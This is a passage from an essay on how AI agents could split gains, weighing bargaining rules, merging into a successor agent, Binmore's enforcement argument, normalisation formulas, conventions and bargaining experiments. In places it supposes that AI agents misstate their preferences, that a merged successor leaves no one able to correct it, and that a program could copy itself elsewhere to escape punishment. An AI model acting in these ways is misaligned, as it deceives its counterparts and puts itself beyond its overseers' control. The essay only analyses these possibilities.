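where *p* is a party's starting priority, *P* is the probability it gave to the observations so far, and *E* is the utility it expects from the action. If the priorities start equal and the cake looks red, the factors are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, sharing it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3.

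These shifts accumulate. If both parties treat the colours as independent, Alice's priority is 729 times Bob's after three red cakes in a row. A party that predicts badly can lose nearly all its influence over the successor through a series of bets it was glad to accept. If the parties have the same beliefs, their priorities stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's formula.

Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have finished revising them in response. This is a strong assumption, since someone who learns that an equally well-informed partner expects green would normally become less sure of red. Efficiency also doesn't settle the starting priorities because, as Critch says, a machine that serves one player and ignores the other is efficient too. Once the cake looks red, Bob gets nothing, so the plan works only if he cannot later demand his half.

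### What each route needs

A proportional deal needs a ratio, a disagreement point and a way to enforce the deal. Each agent keeps its own goals and stays under its own developer's control. It needs to know its gains only for the deals on offer, and it can renegotiate when circumstances change. A merger needs priorities instead of a ratio. It also needs a statement of both agents' goals that can guide the successor in situations neither agent foresaw, and nobody is left to correct a mistake after the handover.

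Luck also affects the routes differently. Suppose two agents have 100 units of a resource and gain nothing without a deal. One of them will turn out to be lucky and get 1.2 points from each unit spent on its goal, while the other gets 1. Each agent is equally likely to be the lucky one. A successor with equal priorities spends all 100 units on the lucky agent's goal, so that agent gets 120 points and the other gets none. The proportional rule with equal weights gives each agent about 54.5 points, whichever one is lucky.

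Before they know who is lucky, both agents prefer the merger, because it offers an average of 60 points. Once they know, the unlucky agent would much rather have the proportional deal. The deal they can sensibly agree on therefore depends on whether anything will hold the unlucky agent to it.

### Binmore's argument about enforcement

Binmore builds a general theory of fairness on this point. He starts from the original position, made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose their society's rules as if they did not know which member they would be. Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of every role would maximise average utility. In the Meeting Game with equal weights, they would choose location 8, where the average gain is 26, over location 6, where it is 24.

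This assumes that something forces them to honour the choice. If nothing does, whoever turns out to be Eve gains only 16 at location 8 and calls for a renegotiation. Binmore's key step is that when nobody has to abide by a coin toss, a deal lasts only if everybody is indifferent to how the coin lands. The best deal of that kind, here location 6, gives equal gains on the society's current scale. Self-policing therefore leads to the egalitarian outcome rather than the utilitarian one reached under outside enforcement.

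An example from the debate over Dai's proposal shows why the coin matters. One country would win a war against another with 90% probability, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. Both could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But if nothing binds the stronger country to the result, it can lose the roll and go to war anyway. That raises the weaker country's chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so the weaker country has no reason to agree to the roll.

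Binmore thinks a company or a trade union can have a utilitarian constitution because courts will enforce it, but a sovereign state cannot, because its judges and police are members of the society with their own interests. Many commercial deals between AI agents are like the company's case, since courts can hold the agents' owners to a contract. It is less clear what outside party could enforce a deal between the most powerful AIs. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi proposes giving AIs property rights so that they come to depend on the human property system and have a reason not to undermine it by stealing. Such a system could also enforce deals among AIs. But a system that AIs respect because they benefit from it is self-policing in Binmore's sense, so it could not act as an outside enforcer for a deal large enough to replace it.

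Binmore does not draw a sharp line between outside enforcement and a group policing itself. Binmore counts strong peer pressure as outside enforcement, but in the lecture treats ridicule, boycotts and expulsion as ways a group polices itself. A reputation system for AI agents could count as either.

The egalitarian half of the argument is harder to apply to AI agents. Self-policing works when the parties are patient, expect to keep meeting and can easily monitor each other. People can't easily hide from punishment because they have bodies. A program that can copy itself elsewhere and return under another name may escape punishment, and then an equal deal is no safer than an unequal one.

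The original position is a further problem. In Binmore's account, people keep an equal deal because reopening it would only send them back to bargain without knowing their roles, where they would have nothing to gain. An AI agent that knows exactly who it is and how strong it is could use its bargaining power instead. Viktor's agent can restart its cancelled jobs as easily after an equal deal as after an unequal one.

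Binmore expects people to behave differently because of their history. He thinks families first shared food as insurance against hunger and later extended the habit to strangers. In a published reply to the lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubts that even people reason this way. He gives the example of drivers at a crossroads, who let the first arrival go because they have learned that other drivers do, without imagining a bargain. Binmore answers that evolution can lead to the same equilibrium as rational bargaining, so nobody has to do the calculation. That is a fair answer about people, but AI agents have not been through the same evolution.

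The argument is strongest when the agents are actually uncertain, as in the example with 100 units. Neither knows which of them will be lucky, so neither has to imagine being the other. Equal gains are then the natural result without enforcement, as long as the unlucky agent can reopen the deal and reopening it puts both agents back where they started.

A merger might enforce itself, since the successor would hold all the resources and no disappointed party would be left to renegotiate with. But the agents must first transfer their resources to the successor, and Binmore insists that without an outside enforcer, the procedure for reaching a deal must be as self-policing as the deal itself. Agents that transfer their resources in instalments may therefore have to keep each instalment about equally attractive to both sides, which would require a standard of comparison.

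### Objections to merging

Dai's critics doubt that advanced AIs will have explicit utility functions. The goals of an agent built on a neural network may exist only as patterns spread through the network, with no formula to copy. Defenders of the proposal reply that agents could isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and have the successor maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. This brings back the problem of units, since one network's scores might run from 0 to 1 and the other's from 0 to 1,000.

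The evaluating part may also be too entangled with the rest of the network to remove. Defenders of merging expect AIs with separable goals to outcompete others over time, because they can merge and cooperate more easily. That is possible, but it assumes that merging is a large advantage and that having separable goals only slightly reduces an AI's ability. There is little evidence for either assumption.

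Agents could also negotiate a successor with compromise values without using utility functions, roughly as parents pass on a mixture of their values to a child. But it would then be harder to check that the successor will act on the compromise. The proportional rule also needs numbers, but agents that estimate their gains badly in one deal can do better in the next, whereas a successor may act on a bad estimate indefinitely.

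Agents also have a reason to misstate their goals. With equal priorities, Eve could double her real gain, from 16 to 32, by doubling the payoffs she reports. Normalising the scales would block this trick, but not all others. By watching the construction site, agents can check whether the successor follows the agreed formula, but not whether the goals in it were reported honestly. Agents that could read each other's networks might catch a false preference, but not a change of units like Eve's.

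## Fixing the scale by formula or common yardstick

Agents that keep their own goals still need a ratio for dividing the gain. Two agents with no shared history could try to calculate one from information they both have, such as the list of possible deals, each agent's utilities, or the price of something both can use. This would suit separately trained agents, because their developers would only have to adopt the same formula.

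### Normalising by range or variance

Range normalisation divides each agent's gains by the difference between its best and worst payoffs. In the Meeting Game, where Adam and Eve choose among ten places to meet, Adam's payoffs run from 0 to 46 and Eve's from 0 to 36. Making the normalised gains as equal as possible is the same as using the proportional rule with comparison weights of 46 and 36. This rule selects location 7, where Adam gains 65% of his range and Eve gains 56% of hers. At location 6 Adam would get only 52%, and at location 8 Eve would get only 44%.

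If Eve doubles all her payoffs, her range doubles and the choice stays the same. But the formula also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add an eleventh place, worth 0 to Adam and −64 to Eve. Eve's range grows from 36 to 100, so each of her gains becomes a much smaller share of it, and the choice moves to location 4. Eve's gain rises from 20 to 30 and Adam's falls from 30 to 15, even though both would rather stay at home than go to the new place.

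Variance normalisation divides an agent's utilities by their standard deviation across the list, which makes a single extreme option matter less. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes an argument for it by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord. If people submit utility functions to be added up, and nobody knows much about what the others want, equal variances give everyone the same chance of changing the result.

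Adam's standard deviation is about 14.9 and Eve's about 11.7, so equalising gains on this scale also selects location 7. Adding the eleventh place moves the choice to location 5 instead of 4. But variance depends on how often each kind of option appears in the list. If location 10 has two entrances and the list counts them as separate places, the choice moves from location 7 to location 6, so Eve gains four points and Adam loses six.

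The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule avoids both problems because it divides each agent's gain by its ideal gain, the most it could gain from any deal acceptable to both sides. Unacceptable options don't affect the scale, no matter how bad or numerous they are. A new acceptable option can still change it, even if nobody chooses that option.

The list of options is a particular problem for AI agents because their options are open-ended. In the token example, the worst outcome for Nadia's agent could be that none of her tests finish, or that Viktor's agent deletes her code. Agents that list different worst outcomes will calculate different ranges from the same formula.

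### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism uses the same scale as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, with 0 for no deal and 1 for the agent's best acceptable deal. It then maximises the sum of the agents' normalised gains instead of equalising them. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, writes the quantity to maximise as

Σ (*b*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) / (*M*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ),

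where *b*ᵢ is agent *i*'s utility from the deal, *q*ᵢ its utility without one and *M*ᵢ its utility from its best acceptable deal. In the Meeting Game this selects location 8, where Adam scores 0.90 and Eve 0.47. The table shows how each formula responds to changes in the list.

| Rule | Original list | Add a place worth 0 to Adam and −64 to Eve | Count location 10 twice | Add a place where Adam gains 60 and Eve gains 0 |
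|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of range | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Equal gains in standard deviations | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Relative utilitarian | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

In the last column, Adam's best option is better than before, though no rule selects it. This change raises his gain from 24 to 30 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule but lowers it from 36 to 12 under relative utilitarianism. Relative utilitarianism gives him less because each of his points is now a smaller share of his best gain and so adds less to the sum.

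Pivato acknowledges that the rule effectively treats getting no deal as morally equivalent for everyone, and does the same for getting the best possible deal. An agent that could at most save its user a few minutes therefore counts as much as one that could save its user's business. Pivato defends the rule by arguing that people who expected a long random series of bargaining problems, with an equal chance of each role, would do better on average under it than under any other rule that does not depend on the units of utility. The proof covers only a certain class of random problems. People in the same position whose utilities were comparable would do better still by adding them up without normalising.

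Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends relative utilitarianism by asking how a consistent arbitrator would deal with risk. Suppose two agents want an item that only one of them can have. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both require the arbitrator to toss a coin. But a consistent arbitrator, like the group in Harsanyi's theorem, cannot prefer the toss to both of its possible results. Both rules would require the toss even if it had a 99% chance of destroying the item, while relative utilitarianism would rule out the toss if there were any risk of destruction.

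Peitler proves that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that meets six conditions. Two of them concern lotteries. If an option is best when lotteries are unavailable, it must still be among the best when they become available, and any mixture of two best options must also be best. The other conditions are efficiency, symmetry, independence of units, and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which applies only when removing options leaves each agent's best outcome unchanged.

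For two agents, the proof starts with a symmetric problem whose efficient outcomes are (1, *x*) and (*x*, 1). By symmetry, the rule must select both. When lotteries are allowed, both remain best, and so does every mixture of them. These mixtures form the line on which the two utilities sum to 1 + *x*, so only the total matters. After rescaling, any other problem fits inside one of this kind with the same best outcomes, so the weak independence condition gives the same result for it.

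This argument counts equally against the proportional rule, which with equal weights would also require the coin toss. Its strength depends on whether a deal has to look like the choice of a single rational agent. It is reasonable to require that of an arbitrator or of a successor with merged goals. But two agents that keep their own goals have no joint preferences that need to be consistent, and each may prefer even a risky toss to letting the other have the item.

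### Treutlein's objection to normalised sums

Treutlein studies agents that cannot communicate, so each has to work out the compromise alone. They expect others who reason as they do to cooperate if they cooperate. If one agent gives up two points of Alice's utility to produce one for Bob, while another gives up one of Bob's to produce one for Alice, Alice and Bob could both be better off. If the first agent instead produced two more points for Alice at a cost of one to Bob, and the second produced one more for Bob at a cost of one to Alice, Alice would gain one point overall and Bob would lose nothing. Treutlein proves that, when the available trade-offs vary smoothly, the combined result is efficient only if all the agents maximise the same weighted sum of utilities.

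Treutlein argues that taking the weights from a normalisation formula can leave an agent worse off than no deal, and gives an example with two players who can each do what they prefer or change their action.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither changes (no deal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 changes | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 changes | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both change | −4 | 2 | −2 |

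The two players' utilities have the same variance, so normalising them does not change the ranking of the sums. The largest sum requires player 1 to change and lose a point. A rational player 1 would refuse, and the compromise would collapse.

No outcome in this example benefits both players, so Pivato's version of relative utilitarianism, which allows only acceptable deals, would correctly leave them where they are. But this restriction does not guarantee that both sides gain when they could. If two risk-neutral agents divide a dollar, every division has the same normalised sum. Peitler notes that, under the rule, giving one agent the whole dollar is therefore as good as any other division.

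Treutlein's remedy is to choose the outcome directly with a bargaining rule, preferably Nash's, and calculate the weights afterwards, so the weights describe the deal but play no part in choosing it. The objection does not apply to agents that use a normalised scale to equalise gains, because their rule selects a deal that benefits both whenever one exists.

### Measuring the options instead of the utilities

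Another approach compares agents using the set of options, which they share, instead of their utility numbers. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, score an option for each agent by the share of all options that the agent finds no better than it. The compromise is the option for which the lower of the two agents' scores is highest. Schools and other institutions already do something similar when they judge an allocation by how many people got their first or second choice.

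Their example has the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus choosing a policy *x* between 0 and 1. Caesar's utility is 1 − *x* and Bibulus's is √*x*. Both utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation changes nothing. Equal utilities require 1 − *x* = √*x*, which gives *x* ≈ 0.382. The common measure is the share of policies that each consul finds no better than *x*. For Caesar these are the policies from *x* to 1, a share of 1 − *x*, and for Bibulus they are the policies from 0 to *x*, a share of *x*. The shares are equal at *x* = 0.5, and this would still be the answer if √*x* were replaced with any other function that rises with *x*.

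Echenique and Núñez also give a procedure for reaching the compromise, called the multimatum. Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus can pick one of them or propose another set at least as large, from which Caesar must pick. If Caesar offers the policies from 0 to 0.3, Bibulus can reply with those from 0.7 to 1, and the best Caesar can do is 0.7. If Caesar offers 0 to 0.6, Bibulus picks 0.6. Caesar does best by offering 0 to 0.5, and Bibulus picks 0.5. An arbitrator can run the procedure without knowing what either consul wants, as long as it can measure the sets.

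Scoring by shares discards information about how much each agent cares. It also ignores the disagreement point. In ordinary cases each agent gets an option it finds at least as good as half of the alternatives, but that option can still be worse than no deal if the agent prefers no deal to most of the alternatives.

Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, also avoid utility numbers. Their mediator uses a "direction oracle", which gives the direction in which an agent would most like to move from the current proposal. It can estimate this direction by asking whether the agent prefers various nearby proposals. The mediator also needs to find each agent's favourite outcome. It then adjusts the proposal *x* repeatedly:

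new *x* = *x* + *α*(*D*₁*v*₁ + *D*₂*v*₂),

where *α* is a small step size, *v* is an agent's preferred direction, with length one, and *D* is the distance from *x* to its favourite outcome.

If the agents' favourites are 0 and 1 and the proposal is 0.3, one agent pulls left with a strength of 0.3 and the other pulls right with a strength of 0.7. The proposal moves right until it reaches 0.5, where the pulls balance. If the pulls didn't depend on distance, they would always be equal and the proposal would stay where it started.

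Gupta and colleagues take the agents' losses to be *x*² and (*x* − 1)², with a loss of 1 each if they make no deal. The direction method, the Nash rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule all select 0.5. Changing the first agent's loss to *x*⁴ preserves its ranking of outcomes but moves the Nash choice to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice to about 0.62, while the direction method still selects 0.5. This stability is useful when the numbers come from a trained model of someone's preferences, which may rank outcomes correctly but distort the distances between them. However, the direction method also ignores real differences in attitude to risk.

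Both methods replace a choice of utility units with a choice of how to measure the options. Suppose two agents are choosing the size of a square building site with sides of up to one kilometre, and one wants the smallest possible site while the other wants the largest. Both methods select a side of 0.5 kilometres if the agents measure sites by side length, but a side of about 0.71 kilometres, which gives half a square kilometre, if they measure by area. Echenique and Núñez prove that any efficient option can be the compromise under some measure, provided it is neither agent's favourite. They say that the measure should be natural and accepted but leave open how to derive it. Agents that disagree about the measure can therefore still argue for any of these options.

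### Money and compute as yardsticks

Money gives both agents a scale that neither invented. An agent's gain from a deal is then the most it would pay for that deal. Peitler gives the example of an item that one agent values at $100 and another at $50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the agent that values it more, but a rule that is independent of units has to treat both agents as if they valued it at $50.

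In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out what a common yardstick requires. The yardstick is a change that people can add to an outcome in any feasible amount, such as giving everyone more of some good. A larger change must always be better for every agent, and adding the same amount to two outcomes must not affect which one an agent prefers. Utilities have a common unit if adding *t* units of the change always raises each agent's utility by *t*. No such yardstick exists if the agents' goals conflict so completely that no change from some starting point would please them all.

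Money often fails the second requirement, because what people want changes as they get richer. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but adding up gains in money ranks them in the opposite order from adding up gains in a genuine common unit. They also show that more than one unit can be valid. For preferences over gambles, a weighted sum of utilities, relative utilitarianism and Nash's product of gains can each be expressed as a sum in some common unit. Their test can therefore rule out an inconsistent scale, but choosing among the consistent ones takes a further judgement.

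Willingness to pay also depends on how much an agent has to spend, so the agent that offers $100 may serve a company with twice the money but no greater need. If every item goes to whoever would pay the most, agents with larger budgets will get most of what they want. Equalising gains in dollars only partly changes this. If the agents can pay each other, the one with the larger budget still gets the item but pays the other $50, leaving each $50 better off. If they cannot pay each other, the richer agent needs fewer goods to reach any given dollar gain, so equal dollar gains favour the poorer one.

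Compute seems a natural alternative for AI agents, since almost all of them can use it, but dividing tokens equally compares what agents use rather than what they gain. With the shared budget of 100 million tokens, the most equal efficient division gives Nadia 28 tests (50.4 million tokens) and Viktor nine experiments (48.6 million). Viktor's ninth experiment takes as many tokens as the first but adds 0.2 points instead of 2.6. An agent whose model needs twice as many tokens per job would also finish only half as many jobs with an equal share. Asking how many tokens each agent would give up for a deal would measure something closer to its gain, but agents with larger allowances could again offer more.

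### Misreporting preferences

Any of these formulas can give an agent a reason to report false preferences. Unnormalised sums are the easiest to exploit, since an agent can scale up all its reported utilities, as Eve could in a merger. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) describes a two-agent case that can be exploited this way, and suggests rescaling each agent's vector of reported values to the same length. This prevents an agent from exaggerating everything at once, but not from exaggerating how much it likes one option compared with another.

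Range normalisation has the same weakness. Eve's payoff from location 10 is 0. If she reports it as −64, her range becomes 100 and the rule picks location 4 instead of location 7, which raises her real gain from 20 to 30. The agents never go to location 10, so her behaviour will never expose the lie.

An agent gains nothing under the direction method by exaggerating how strong its preferences are, since the method uses only directions and favourites, but it can gain by lying about its favourite. If two agents truthfully report favourites of 0.2 and 1, the process stops at 0.6. If the first agent pretends that its favourite is 0, the process stops at 0.5, which is closer to 0.2.

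Peitler's bargaining procedure tests inflated claims by letting agents bet on them. Each agent proposes a deal and rates how good it is for every agent on the scale from 0 to 1. If there are two different proposals and their ratings have different totals, the procedure tests the one with the higher total. Each agent in turn can accept the deal or take a gamble. With a probability equal to the proposal's rating for that agent, the gamble gives the agent its favourite outcome, and otherwise there is no deal.

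In the Meeting Game, location 8 offers Eve 16 points, which is 0.47 of her best gain of 34. If the winning proposal sets this value at 0.6, she rejects the proposal, because a 60% chance of gaining 34 averages 20.4 points. Peitler assumes that some relative utilitarian deal benefits every agent and that each agent has a favourite outcome that gives the others nothing. Under these assumptions, the procedure leads to a relative utilitarian deal.

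Both this procedure and the multimatum assume that the agents know each other's preferences, though neither requires an arbitrator who knows them. Caesar cannot work out how generous to be without knowing what Bibulus would do with a counterproposal. This assumption is demanding for separately trained agents, which may have only a rough estimate of what their own users want.

### Using an approximate scale

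Agents may not need an exact scale. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato, 2011) shows how to rank some outcomes when people can make only rough comparisons. One outcome is better than another if it gives a larger total on every scale that fits those comparisons. Suppose Adam and Eve agree only that one of Eve's points is worth between 1 and 1.4 of Adam's. If they move from location 3 to location 8, Adam gains 24 points and Eve loses 16, which are worth at most 22.4 of his. Location 8 is therefore better on every scale they accept. If one of Eve's points could be worth as much as two of Adam's, her loss could be worth 32 of his points, and neither location would be better on every scale.

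The same idea can narrow the choice under the proportional rule. On the original list, range and variance normalisation both make Adam's comparison weight about 1.28 times Eve's, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky scale makes it 1.18 times hers. The rule switches from location 6 to location 7 when this ratio passes 1.2. Agents that accept all three formulas as reasonable can therefore rule out the other eight locations. They still have to choose between gains of 24 each and gains of 30 for Adam and 20 for Eve, and each can see which formulas favour it.

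## How conventions can supply the comparison

A convention lets agents take the ratio of gains from what others like them already do, rather than calculate it from their own problem with a formula. A convention is a regularity that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it, even though another would also have worked. British drivers, for example, keep left because other British drivers do. If people in Adam's and Eve's positions usually settle on gains of 3:2, Adam and Eve have a reason to choose location 7 over location 6, a choice the formulas left unresolved.

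### Binmore's social indices

Binmore's theory of fairness starts with the folk theorem of game theory, which shows that a very wide range of arrangements can last when a group can police itself. Self-interest alone therefore isn't enough for people to choose among them. Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way to make this choice in everyday matters, such as who goes through a door first or how much to take of a popular dish.

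Judging what is fair requires comparing being one person in one situation with being another person in another. Binmore calls preferences of this kind empathetic preferences. In an example Ślepowroński takes from Binmore, someone might rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple, knowing that Eve is modest and that Adam likes apples but doesn't mind being naked. Each position is judged by the tastes of the person in it. Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a single rate of exchange between Adam's units of utility and Eve's summarises all of someone's empathetic preferences between the two. Someone who thinks gaining three units as Adam is as good as gaining two as Eve has a rate of three to two.

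That is still only one person's opinion. To explain why people in the same society have similar rates, Binmore starts with the family. Evolution should lead animals to care about relatives according to how many genes they share, so an animal should value a full cousin's welfare one eighth as much as its own. When sharing spread beyond the family, people treated strangers as relatives, but biology could not determine how closely related to treat each one. Culture instead gave each person a number, which Binmore calls a social index. People learn these numbers by unconsciously imitating those they admire or respect.

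The last step turns the indices into a division. Binmore (2001), in *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, writes the rule as

*g*ₐ / *w*ₐ = *g*ₑ / *w*ₑ,

where *g*ₐ and *g*ₑ are Adam's and Eve's gains and *w*ₐ and *w*ₑ are their indices. This is the proportional rule, with the indices as comparison weights. Psychologists had already found the same equation in experiments on what people consider fair. But they had no theory of what determines a person's index, which could depend on status, effort or need.

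Some accounts define the index the other way round. Ślepowroński multiplies each person's payoffs by the index before equalising them, so a person with a smaller index gains more under the egalitarian rule. A standard that gives Adam and Eve gains of 3:2 then has indices of 2:3. The 2001 paper also inverts the ratio in one place.

Binmore's examples conflict on whether higher status brings a larger or smaller share. In the 2001 paper, he mentions the poor relative at a nineteenth-century dinner table who had better not take a large portion. In the later lecture, he predicts that people will always think it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share. So even if the theory is right, an outsider could not easily work out a society's indices from its social ranks. An AI agent would have to learn them by watching how people divide things.

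### How the indices drift

Binmore argues that, in a fixed context, social evolution will change indices based on custom until the proportional rule selects the same outcome as the Nash rule. In the Meeting Game, that outcome is location 7, where the gains are 30 and 20. If Adam and Eve's society began with equal indices, it would at first choose location 6, with gains of 24 each. The indices would then drift towards 3:2, and the fair choice would move to location 7.

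The ratio now comes from actual deals, so it adjusts to any change of units, which answers one objection to the proportional rule. If we double Eve's numbers, the Nash gains become 30 and 40 and the indices settle at 3:4, but the pair still meet at location 7.

But this standard does little to help the weaker side. Once the indices have settled at values that produce the Nash outcome, a fair division gives people roughly what they could have got by bargaining without appealing to fairness. Binmore accepts this, and describes fairness as a way of balancing power rather than a substitute for it.

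The standard matters when circumstances change faster than custom. Suppose Adam and Eve can agree on lotteries, and the eleventh location from the earlier example opens, with gains of 60 for Adam and 12 for Eve.

| Stage | Ratio of indices | Adam's gain | Eve's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten locations, indices settled | 1.5:1 | 30 | 20 |
| Eleventh location opens, indices unchanged | 1.5:1 | 34.2 | 22.8 |
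| Indices settle again | 2.4:1 | 44.4 | 18.5 |

At first both sides gain, and they can agree immediately because they already share a ratio. Once the indices have gradually readjusted, the old standard no longer protects Eve, and she is worse off than before the new location opened.

The drift is the least secure part of the theory. The 2001 paper states the result but leaves the argument to an earlier book. It also says the prediction holds only under ideal conditions. Binmore expects the indices to differ between contexts even within one culture, so two people who share food at 3:2 may have no settled ratio for sharing tools.

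### Conventions that need no comparison

Sugden's crossroads example, from the reply to Binmore, suggests that people can solve many of these problems without comparing anyone's gains. Drivers let whoever arrives first go first because others do, and they come to see breaking this rule as unfair because it harms people who relied on it. Sugden thinks the rule spread because it is easy to learn, use and extend to new situations by analogy, which are advantages unrelated to utility.

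The rule would also work for the token budget that Nadia's and Viktor's agents share. If Nadia's agent submits its jobs first, all 40 tests run and enough tokens remain for five experiments. If Viktor's agent goes first, all ten experiments run and enough tokens remain for 25 tests. Both results are efficient, and neither agent has to know what the other's jobs are worth.

However, the rule always selects one of the two extreme deals. If the agents took turns going first, Nadia's average gain would be 13.0 and Viktor's would be 9.08. If they alternated between the two middle deals, with seven and eight experiments, Nadia's average would be the same and Viktor's would rise to 9.48. The rule also rewards speed. Drivers have little control over when they reach a crossroads, but a developer can build an agent that submits its jobs within milliseconds.

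Binmore agrees in his reply that norms usually develop through slow cultural evolution, but he thinks fairness norms have a special structure, which Sugden denies. Binmore's point that evolution and rational bargaining can reach the same equilibrium doesn't explain the convention at the crossroads, where giving way to the first arrival is only one of several possible equilibria. Sugden's account explains that case better. Binmore's would be more useful in a new situation with no obvious first arrival, if people do have indices to apply.

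### How a ratio can become a convention

Simulations can show whether agents would reach a common ratio without reasoning about fairness. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, Vanderschraaf (2018) models agents that learn from repeated experience what to expect from each other. They can settle on several different conventions in the same bargaining problem. Vanderschraaf concludes that two of these, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff, would stand out to the agents, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two conflict.

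Equal gains can stand out only to agents that already see the gains on a common scale. In an example from Vanderschraaf's notes, the theorists Howard Raiffa and Richard Braithwaite both proposed egalitarian solutions to the same two-person game, but they recommended different divisions because they scaled the payoffs differently. Vanderschraaf thinks the simulations support comparing utilities in problems of fair division, but the simulations don't show where the common scale comes from.

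*Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, comes closer to explaining this. In its model, members of two large groups meet repeatedly in random pairs, one from each group, and each names a division. If they name the same one, they get the payoffs it specifies, and otherwise they get nothing. Agents usually choose the best reply to what the other group did last time, but occasionally deviate. In the very long run, the groups spend most of their time at whichever convention is hardest to disrupt, which depends on how the agents deviate.

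| | Agents may deviate to any demand | Agents deviate only to higher demands |
|---|---|---|
| All deviations are equally likely | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
| Costly deviations are rarer | A new rule, the "logit" solution | Egalitarian |

An agent that demands more than usual will probably fail to match its partner, so it risks losing its usual payoff. Agents with small payoffs risk the least, so they demand more most often. If enough of them do so at once, the other group's best reply is to give in, and the convention changes. The most durable convention is therefore the one that gives the poorer group as much to lose as possible, which means equal payoffs.

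These payoffs are equal on a scale based on behaviour, where two possible losses count as equal if they discourage deviation equally. Suppose one group is as willing to try a higher demand with 20 points at risk as the other is with 10. By the same reasoning, the lasting convention gives the first group twice the payoff of the second. The comparison weights then measure how readily each group pushes for more, so in this model too the standard reflects a form of bargaining power.

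Hwang and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 participants in Hong Kong to test how people deviate from best replies. In each of five sessions, two groups of ten played for 200 rounds. Participants saw their own payoffs and the other group's previous choices, but not the other group's payoffs. More than 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 could be read as attempts to get more, and people deviated more often when they had less to lose. This pattern favours the egalitarian convention in the long run.

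In the short run, three of the five sessions settled on the Nash outcome, one on the egalitarian outcome and one on the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. A laboratory session is too short to test the long-run prediction. Vanderschraaf, like Sugden, objects that related models may be of little use for understanding real conventions because they take so long to reach their final state. The result also depends on the game. If agents that ask for too little still get what they asked for, the same pattern of deviations leads to an outcome between the Nash and egalitarian ones.

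Competition for partners can also determine the ratio. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* describes simulations of 500 individuals, some of whom produce twice as much as others. They meet in pairs, and one member of each pair offers a share of what they will produce together to the other, who can accept or look for another partner. Individuals who accumulate more have more offspring, who inherit their offers and demands with small mutations.

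When finding another partner was easy, low producers evolved to give high producers 66% of the joint product, and high producers gave low producers 33%. Equal producers split evenly. These shares matched what each side contributed. When finding another partner was hard, whoever made the offer kept most of the product.

The division depends on what each individual could get elsewhere. Two high producers make four units together, or two each. A low producer who wants to work with a high producer must therefore offer two of the three units they would make. The low producer keeps one unit, the same as they could get by working with another low producer. The paper presents this as an answer to Kalai's open question about where the proportions come from.

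If the disagreement point is what each side could earn with another partner, the deal gives neither side any gain. Competition has fixed the shares by leaving nothing to bargain over, so it answers a slightly different question from how to divide gains. Competition could fix shares this way among AI agents in a large market where many sellers offer the same service. It would not help Nadia's and Viktor's agents, which have to share one budget and cannot look for another partner.

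### What human bargainers do

Hwang and colleagues ran three pilot sessions in which participants could see the other group's payoffs. In all three, participants settled on the egalitarian outcome within a few rounds. Three sessions are weak evidence, but older experiments tested the effect of visible payoffs more directly.

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which 30 pairs of students bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it equally. Ten more did the same even though one side could not take more than 60 cents. The last ten pairs divided 60 chips, each worth one cent to one student and two cents to the other. Every pair gave 40 chips to the first student and 20 to the second, so both received 40 cents. The Nash rule would have given each student 30 chips.

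This result has a limitation, because money is not the same as utility. Roth and Malouf had avoided this problem in 1979 by having pairs divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning a prize. A player could only win the prize or get nothing, so the chance of winning serves as a utility scale from 0 to 1, whatever the size of the prize. Any rule that uses only utilities and treats the players alike would divide the tickets equally.

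One player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. When players knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally. When they knew both, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets on average. Equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50 tickets. So people compared gains in money when they could, but many compromised between equal money and equal tickets.

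In the 1982 experiment, pairs divided chips worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other. Again, the agreements moved towards equal money only when both players knew both values. In some of the games, each chip given to the second player left two fewer for the first. If the players cared only about money, the Nash rule would give the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5. Players who didn't know each other's values mostly took 50 each, because the number of chips was the only quantity they could both see.

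People didn't insist on equality when it was wasteful. In another game, one player could receive up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and both could get their maximum at once. The strict proportional rule with equal weights would give them 30 each, but 17 of 19 pairs agreed on 60 and 30.

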